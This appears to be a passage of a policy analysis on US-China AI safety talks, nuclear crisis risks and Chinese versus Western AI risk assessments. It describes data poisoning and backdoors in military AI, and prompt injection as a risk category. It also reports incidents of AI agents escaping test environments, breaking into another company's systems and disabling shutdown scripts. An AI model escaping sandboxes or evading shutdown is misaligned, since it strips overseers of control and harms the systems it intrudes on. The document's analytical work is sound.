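This first step is well documented, since governments regularly spy on each other's military networks. In the second step, B's technicians discover the intruders but can't tell whether they are spying on the system or preparing to disable it, because both require much the same access. American officials made a mistake at this stage in February 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, they suspected Iraq of breaking into Defense Department computers, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and their Israeli mentor.

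AI makes the third step worse. B's engineers need to know whether the intruders changed anything. They can compare the model's weights with a clean copy, if they have one, but false entries in the data the system has collected since are much harder to find. If the intruders reached the training data, there may be no clean copy. The evidence for this step comes from experiments on civilian models, such as Souly and colleagues' experiments with 250 poisoned documents, not from a military system.

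In the fourth step, the system reports that A is preparing to launch missiles. The cause could be tampering or an ordinary error. False warnings have also occurred without modern AI. In September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI system that combined several sources might have avoided this error, but it might also have made a false alarm more convincing.

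The remaining steps are conjecture. B's leaders connect the intrusion with the warning, conclude that A is blinding them before an attack, and disperse their missiles or strike first while they still can. If they only disperse them, A sees the movement, doesn't know the reason and raises its own alert. No known cyber intrusion has started a war in this way. In 1998 the Americans investigated instead of retaliating at once, and in 1983 Petrov had a reason to doubt his computer. Both had time to think, and faster weapons and faster advice could take that time away.

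Xiao's scenario requires fewer coincidences, because a malfunction can look like an attack without any intruder. It is also easier to defuse, because A can call B and explain that its own drone or software misbehaved. If A's spies were inside B's command system, A would have to admit it to reassure B, which governments rarely do.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, considers the statement mostly symbolic but also a sign that the two rivals can agree on risks that humanity can't bear.

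The statement covers only the final decision. A president who makes that decision personally may still rely on a false warning from a spoofed sensor or poisoned data. The statement also provides no means of verification, and neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines and detailed risk assessments, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. One useful red line would be that no warning counts as confirmed until a second source that doesn't rely on the same AI system supports it. Each country could adopt this rule for its own safety without trusting the other.

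### Groups without a government

In March 2026 Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. The centre does commissioned research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, and holds unofficial talks with the American think tank Brookings. Misuse by non-state groups is a convenient topic for the Chinese and American governments because they can discuss it without discussing their own hackers.

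Lu's warning about backdoors in nuclear command systems comes from this collection. He suggests that a group could use such a backdoor to blackmail a state, but he describes no case. The group would have to reach a heavily guarded system or one of its suppliers, which is difficult even for an intelligence service. His point about false-flag operations is more plausible. A group that made an attack on one country look like the work of another country could start the chain of misreadings without touching a nuclear system.

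The collection's documented cases are much less dramatic. Sun describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of the regional branch of Islamic State circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. Xiao writes that evidence of real misuse is still at an early stage, though she sees growing evidence of AI-assisted hacking. She considers chemical, biological and nuclear attacks unlikely but thinks their consequences could be extreme.

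Sun also concedes, unusually for a Chinese scholar, that existing export controls make it somewhat harder for unidentified users to obtain powerful models, though he writes that the controls mostly serve technological competition. TC260, by contrast, describes foreign export controls only as a threat. Sun recommends multilateral controls on powerful models and key equipment, and wants cloud companies to check who is training large models on their computers.

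In the most urgent forecast, a group of Western and Chinese scientists predicted that non-state groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The scientists met in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives their statement in Chinese and English.

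The English version calls some damage "now likely", while the Chinese translation calls it hard to avoid. The English version says "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The signatories don't explain how they arrived at either pair of numbers, so both are best read as rhetoric.

Eight months later, the forecast seems right about access. Anyone with suitable hardware can download GLM-5.3, and the group in Changsha included two undergraduates. The scientists also expected significant damage, which is harder to confirm because observers had seen no proportionate rise in attacks by mid-September.

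They recommend, among other measures, testing models before release, giving vetted defenders early access, and exchanging warning signs between the main AI countries. They want a legal agreement, not just voluntary promises, to determine when developers must delay a model. For open-weight models, they suggest filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, much as Moonshot later did with hacking material.

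### Geneva and the two-year pause

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after the Biden administration had pushed hard for them. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an insider attributes Beijing's early "cold shoulder" to export controls and growing competition. China changed its mind after realising that the world expected leadership from both countries and that it had little to lose by talking.

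The official newspaper Global Times praised the meeting in the headline of its report, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), but just below it blamed "US hegemony" for undermining cooperation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* adds that the United States left China out of a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco a few months later. Zheng blames the failure on disagreements between the two sides and on the change of government in Washington.

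### The dialogue after Mythos

Geopolitechs argues that Mythos shocked the US government into returning to the subject of AI in its talks with China. The timing fits. On 24 April 2026, 17 days after Anthropic presented the model, a US Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda of the next summit. But Mythos can't be the only reason. Trump and Xi had already discussed cooperation on AI in South Korea in 2025, and in January 2026 a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called for new official talks.

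Geopolitechs gives three American motives for talks with China. If Washington makes its developers test models before release, it will want Chinese developers to slow down too. If it tries to keep dangerous models away from criminals, it will fail unless China does the same. It may also want limits on military uses of AI.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two presidents agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups, and he expected talks within four to eight weeks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September, more than 18 weeks after the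 visit, that the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations.

### Reasons for hope and doubt

Experts in both countries who are hopeful about talks point to the danger the two countries share. At a Brookings event in July, one speaker described "mutual anxiety" about AI's effect on national security and the fear of "sleepwalking" into a conflict, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Zheng considers misuse by non-state groups a promising subject for talks because it is fairly technical and does not require either country to limit its own AI development. Xiao calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends joint exercises, a way to report incidents and exchanges on testing methods.

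The American sceptic McGuire predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue alongside maximum pressure through export controls. The Carnegie Endowment also sees a problem in trading "chips for safety", because delivered chips stay in China and a promise to test models more carefully is hard to check.

Chinese sceptics see the export controls as the main reason for distrust, so McGuire's pressure could confirm their suspicion that safety talks are meant to hold China back. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint tests could be used to spy on Chinese companies, and that any deep inspection of a model would probably cross a red line. But without inspections, neither side can easily verify that the other is keeping its promises. Other sceptics doubt that an American commitment would survive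 Congress or the next election.

The two countries also disagree about which risks are urgent. American experts in unofficial talks focus on catastrophes and loss of control, while Chinese officials and companies focus on current problems such as chip restrictions and content rules. CAICT's ranking from November 2025 supports this description, since it gave loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term, although the harm would be very severe.

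Bureaucracy could stop the talks even if both presidents want them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and follow up on decisions, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considers China's industry ministry the best counterpart on standards and its foreign ministry the best on international rules. Sending only diplomats would risk the same result as the earlier talks in Geneva.

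### China's plans for international bodies

Beijing doesn't want to settle the subject with Washington alone, because it presents itself as a voice for developing countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted the idea again that autumn, but there were still few details, according to AI Safety in China. CISS reports that the organisation has since been launched in Shanghai and that some American policy experts see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI.

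In November 2025, experts at the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China organises, made a more specific proposal for a system centred on the United Nations, with shared tools for testing models and early warnings across borders. In an emergency, countries could suspend dangerous experiments or stop using a model. A Chinese researcher and a British-based researcher led the work, which had about 40 contributors. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions didn't mention AI safety, so the proposal reflects the experts' views more than the leadership's.

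A broad organisation could help countries that cannot test models themselves. It would be less useful for preventing a military misunderstanding between China and the United States, because that requires a fast, confidential channel between the two governments.

### The autumn summits and the position in December 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November.

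| Date | Meeting | Result on AI or crisis communication |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Channel for AI incidents; dialogue planned for November; agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication |
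| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to Bessent, humans always involved in military decisions that use AI |

The September results are the most practical, although ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. The two governments also used different names for the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the usual term.

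On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods through the dialogue and use the channel to warn each other quickly of serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is a sensible start because neither side has to reveal a model. For the channel to work, both sides need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and who will answer warnings at night. The channel would suit incidents such as a runaway agent or a malfunctioning drone, but a government whose spies had caused an incident would still have a reason to keep quiet.

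After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement goes further than the Lima statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak standard, because an officer who has three seconds to approve each target meets it and, like the employee in the power company's control room, can do little to correct a deceived system.

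In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions leave room for bilateral agreements but little room for the UN system that Chinese experts want.

Washington issued new chip export rules three days before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new rules to test the improved relationship. Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

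## Where Chinese and Western assessments agree and differ

The new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents will help only if both governments recognise the same events as dangerous. They mostly agree on the technical dangers. Framework 3.0 overlaps heavily with three assessments from outside China, although each has a different purpose.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies deliberate attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system fail, corrupt its answers, extract private data or get around its restrictions. The classification doesn't cover accidents or models that escape human control.

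The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers these too. In *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Liu and Yuan (2026) write that more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the report under Yoshua Bengio. It is therefore not purely Western, although Britain launched the series and Bengio works in Canada. Its three groups of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society) resemble TC260's application, inherent and derivative classes.

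The closest European equivalent is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Developers can choose to sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

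| Risk | Framework 3.0 | Assessments from outside China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Inherent | NIST | Named by both |
| Prompt injection and crafted inputs | Inherent | NIST | Named by both |
| Leaks of training data | Inherent | NIST | Named by both |
| Theft of model weights | Inherent | European code | Named by both |
| Hijacked AI agents | Application | NIST | Named by both |
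| AI-assisted hacking | Application | International report, European code | Named by both |
| Knowledge useful for weapons | Added in version 2.0 | International report, European code | Named by both |
| Lost jobs | Derivative | International report | Named by both |
| Loss of control | Derivative, and part of a guiding principle | International report (a malfunction), European code (one of four risks) | Ranked differently |
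| Political content | "Illegal information" in data and output | Manipulation only | Named by China only |
| Supply cut-offs | Inherent | – | Named by China only |

Nine of the eleven risks appear in both Chinese and Western assessments. This agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because engineers in China and the West study similar models and read the same research. China's Ministry of State Security apparently took its figures on poisoning from an American medical experiment, and Shanghai AI Laboratory measures hacking skills with an American benchmark. Still, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026), which retells a Guardian report.

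### Political content

Both sides worry about networks of fake accounts that spread invented stories before an election. The European code would treat this as harmful manipulation, and the International AI Safety Report covers influence operations. They disagree about chatbots that give citizens true but unflattering facts about the ruling party. None of the three assessments from outside China counts an honest answer as a risk, while China's generative AI standard lists subversion of state power first.

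The same concern appears in Framework 3.0's technical entries. When TC260 describes injection attacks, the harm it mentions is a model bypassing its safeguards and outputting illegal information, which in China includes some political speech. NIST is more concerned with stolen data and misused tools. A Chinese and an American engineer could therefore install the same filter against injected instructions but test it for different outputs.

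The US government also makes political demands of AI models. A 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet the White House's standard of ideological neutrality. Companies can still offer the public models that fail this standard, whereas Chinese companies must meet their government's political demands to run a public chatbot.

### Supply cut-offs

NIST uses the term "supply chain" more narrowly than TC260, for cases in which a developer obtains a poisoned model or dataset from someone else. TC260 covers that risk under components and also includes the risk that supplies of a sound product stop.

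One reason to leave embargoes out of a technical list is that engineers can do little about them beyond keeping spare parts and testing replacement software. But a hospital suffers the same outage whether a hacker disables its AI model or a foreign provider closes its account, which is the argument for including them.

Western governments also treat dependence as a security problem, but they usually address it outside their assessments of AI's cybersecurity risks, so the difference is smaller than it appears in the table. Members of Congress compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecom equipment, and the United States set up Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips and AI.

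### The weight given to loss of control

TC260 has written about the danger of AI escaping human control since its first framework. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says the 2024 version did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later linked the new principle on preventing loss of control to threats to human survival. In Framework 3.0 itself, TC260 calls for timely action against risks to "human survival and development" and to national security.

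TC260 gives loss of control relatively little space. Its classification of risks takes up about 19 pages in English, and only three of them cover the derivative class, which includes loss of control along with jobs, energy and ethics. Page counts are a crude measure, however, and TC260 discusses models that disable shutdown scripts in another class.

There is more reason to doubt how China applies its rules in practice. In July 2026, ChinaTalk saw little sign that official checks on new models covered dangerous capabilities as well as content. According to The News International, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment sees a shift this year from regulating what AI says to regulating what it does. Both can be right, because regulators can draft rules faster than they can enforce them. Companies have had to file their chatbots with regulators since 2023, but the mandatory standard for agents isn't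 due until 2027.

CAICT's November 2025 ranking, which gave loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority, weighs severity against likelihood. The result can depend heavily on the probability assigned to a rare catastrophe. Suppose, hypothetically, that data poisoning causes ten incidents a year, each costing 100 million yuan, for a total of one billion yuan, and that a catastrophic loss of control would cost 100 trillion yuan. If the yearly probability of that catastrophe is one in a million, the expected loss is 100 million yuan a year, and poisoning deserves more attention. If the probability is one in 10,000, the expected loss is ten billion yuan, and loss of control deserves more attention. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these figures.

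Others share CAICT's view that loss of control is unlikely soon. The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, and noted that experts disagreed widely about the future. The European code avoids having to rank the risk by requiring signatories to examine loss of control in every case, however unlikely they think it is. This is the safer method for a harm that nobody could reverse.

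Both judgements also predate some of the most relevant incidents. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the UK AI Security Institute's test environment, The Straits Times reports. Neither case came close to a permanent loss of control, but the Kimi K3 case makes it harder for Chinese officials to see escapes as an American problem.

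### The other state as part of the threat

A fair comparison has to match similar institutions, such as NIST and TC260. NIST classifies attacks without accusing any government. TC260 does much the same in most of its entries, but its technical document is more political than NIST's because it blames unnamed "individual countries" for supply cut-offs.

The security services' assessments are more alike. Chen Yixin names two American models as a danger to China's infrastructure, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls China the country best placed to launch AI-powered attacks on Britain. The British agency separates current attacks from a forecast for 2028, but Chen doesn't give a date or an example.

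Western companies go further than Chinese ones in treating a rival's progress in AI as a threat in itself, even without an attack. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that America and the rest of the world would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Chinese officials take a similar view of American progress when they describe the country's technological leadership as hegemony.

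Treating the other state as a threat makes it harder to share safety warnings. An engineer who discovers that a model has escaped from a test would want to warn every laboratory using similar software, but a government that sees its rival as the main danger will hesitate to pass the warning on.

### Doctrine, position and translation

Chinese doctrine best explains the political content of Chinese assessments. Officials made political security the foundation of that doctrine years before modern chatbots existed, and have kept it there as Chinese models have improved. But the doctrine covers so many subjects that it could justify listing almost any risk. Because it stayed the same between 2024 and 2026, it can't explain why loss of control became more prominent in that period.

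A country's position in the technology race better explains whether it worries about supply cut-offs, since buyers of chips have to fear an embargo and sellers don't. If position matters, China should act more like the United States when it has something to withhold, and it did so in October 2026 when it proposed its own controls on AI exports. The United States should also worry about supplies it can't produce alone, and addressing that worry is one purpose of Pax Silica. Europe is harder to explain, because it depends on American chips and models but its code doesn't list supply cut-offs as a risk. However, the code dates from 2025, before Washington briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and it mainly covers what developers should do about their own products.

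Translation explains less of the difference between Chinese and Western assessments, though it often makes them harder to compare. The English text of National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* sometimes translates the single word *anquan* as "safety and security", so a reader could wrongly think the Chinese drafters distinguished the two.

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), causes a more serious misunderstanding. In Framework 3.0, TC260 uses it for an agent that misbehaves and for a single robot that malfunctions in a group, as well as in the principle on keeping AI under human control. Anyone who only counts the uses of *shikong* will therefore overestimate Chinese concern about catastrophe. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, separates "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control, which distinguishes a robot hitting a shelf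 from a system that nobody can stop.

Chinese and Western assessments differ partly in wording, but most of the real differences come from doctrine and position. Chinese doctrine treats both software flaws and criticism of the Party as security risks, and China is the target of an embargo.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Critics say that Chinese warnings about AI serve censorship and domestic industry. Others, including Sheehan and Singer, see real concern about misuse and loss of control. No one can observe the motives of a whole government, but a warning is more credible if the body that issues it accepts some disadvantage.

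By this test, some Chinese warnings look sincere. Beijing restricted OpenClaw in government offices while Chinese cities were subsidising companies that built on it. CAICT published poor results for Chinese coding models although its parent ministry promotes the industry. The draft ban on exporting malicious-code generators would reduce Chinese companies' sales.

Other warnings require no sacrifice from Beijing. Telling companies to replace American security software created business for Chinese suppliers, and warnings about hostile political content justify controls the Party already wanted. Such warnings are therefore weak evidence of danger by themselves, though the officials who issue them aren't necessarily lying, since a censor can sincerely believe that foreign propaganda is dangerous.

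The state newspaper Global Times applies a similar test to American companies in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei called for slower development a day after reports that Anthropic was planning an enormous share offering. Anthropic had also agreed to buy computing power, including deals worth US$35 billion with Lambda, US$45 billion with Nscale and more than US$100 billion with Amazon. OpenAI supported the call days after releasing a new model. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, concludes that the leading companies want to turn a temporary advantage into permanent barriers for their competitors.

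His economic argument is plausible. Liu Dian, of Fudan University, adds that a large company can pay for audits and safety tests more easily than a newcomer can. The suspicion isn't limited to China. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture".

The claim that a sincere company would already have slowed down is weaker, because if Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would continue and safety would improve little. A country can likewise propose arms control without first giving up its own weapons. Beijing needs the same defence against charges of insincerity, because it warns about AI agents while promoting their rapid adoption.

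On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he believed that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes his claim that many executives express less fear to the press than they feel. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western alarm is just marketing, at least among the people who build the models. It shows that Coxon was sincere, but he could still be wrong.

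A source's motives matter less when outsiders can test its claims. A company promoting a share offering can still report a real software flaw, and a ministry with censors can still describe a badly configured agent correctly. Motives matter most for claims with little public evidence, such as Chen's account of hostile AI campaigns or Anthropic's attribution of an attack to the Chinese state.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

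In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models and accepted that it would "require cooperation with China". Elon Musk agreed within hours, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps.

The same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. It also set the goal of keeping democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only harm global governance.

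In Framework 3.0, released the same day, TC260 warned that AI might improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, notes a similar contrast with Chen's essay from the day before. The two positions are consistent because a government can recognize the risk and still refuse to slow development.

Chinese experts mostly criticized Amodei's proposed remedy. Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. But she also takes AI risks seriously, and warned in the spring that countries could mistake a military AI malfunction for an attack.

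China's lag behind the United States in AI explains much of its resistance to a pause. Suppose that Chinese models are six months behind. If only American companies paused for three months, the gap would shrink to three months. If both countries paused, it would stay at six, and if Washington also tightened chip controls during the pause, it would probably grow afterwards. A Chinese leader who fully accepted the warnings about AI could still refuse a joint pause with tighter chip controls. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms.

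The commerce ministry's argument was weaker when it treated the essay as evidence of US policy. Stan describes the text as a chief executive's personal blog post, and President Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "hoax" within days. The US government had adopted the chip controls Amodei supported, but not the slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported before the September summit that neither leader seemed interested in one. China's refusal therefore can't be explained only by its being behind in the race, since the government of the leading country refused too.

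The proposal would also have been hard to carry out. Leicht and Singer (2026) argue in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress. Unlike Anthropic, China hasn't proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards let developers commission outside assessments and envisage external researchers testing open models, according to The Straits Times. These assessments and tests could reveal that a model is dangerous, but they couldn't show that a company had stopped training new ones.

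In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) wants China and the United States to slow down, but also recommends direct channels through which companies and researchers can share safety information. These channels would avoid most of Beijing's objections because they wouldn't require China to accept chip controls or stay behind. They would still need competitors to trust each other, which is difficult even within one country. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.
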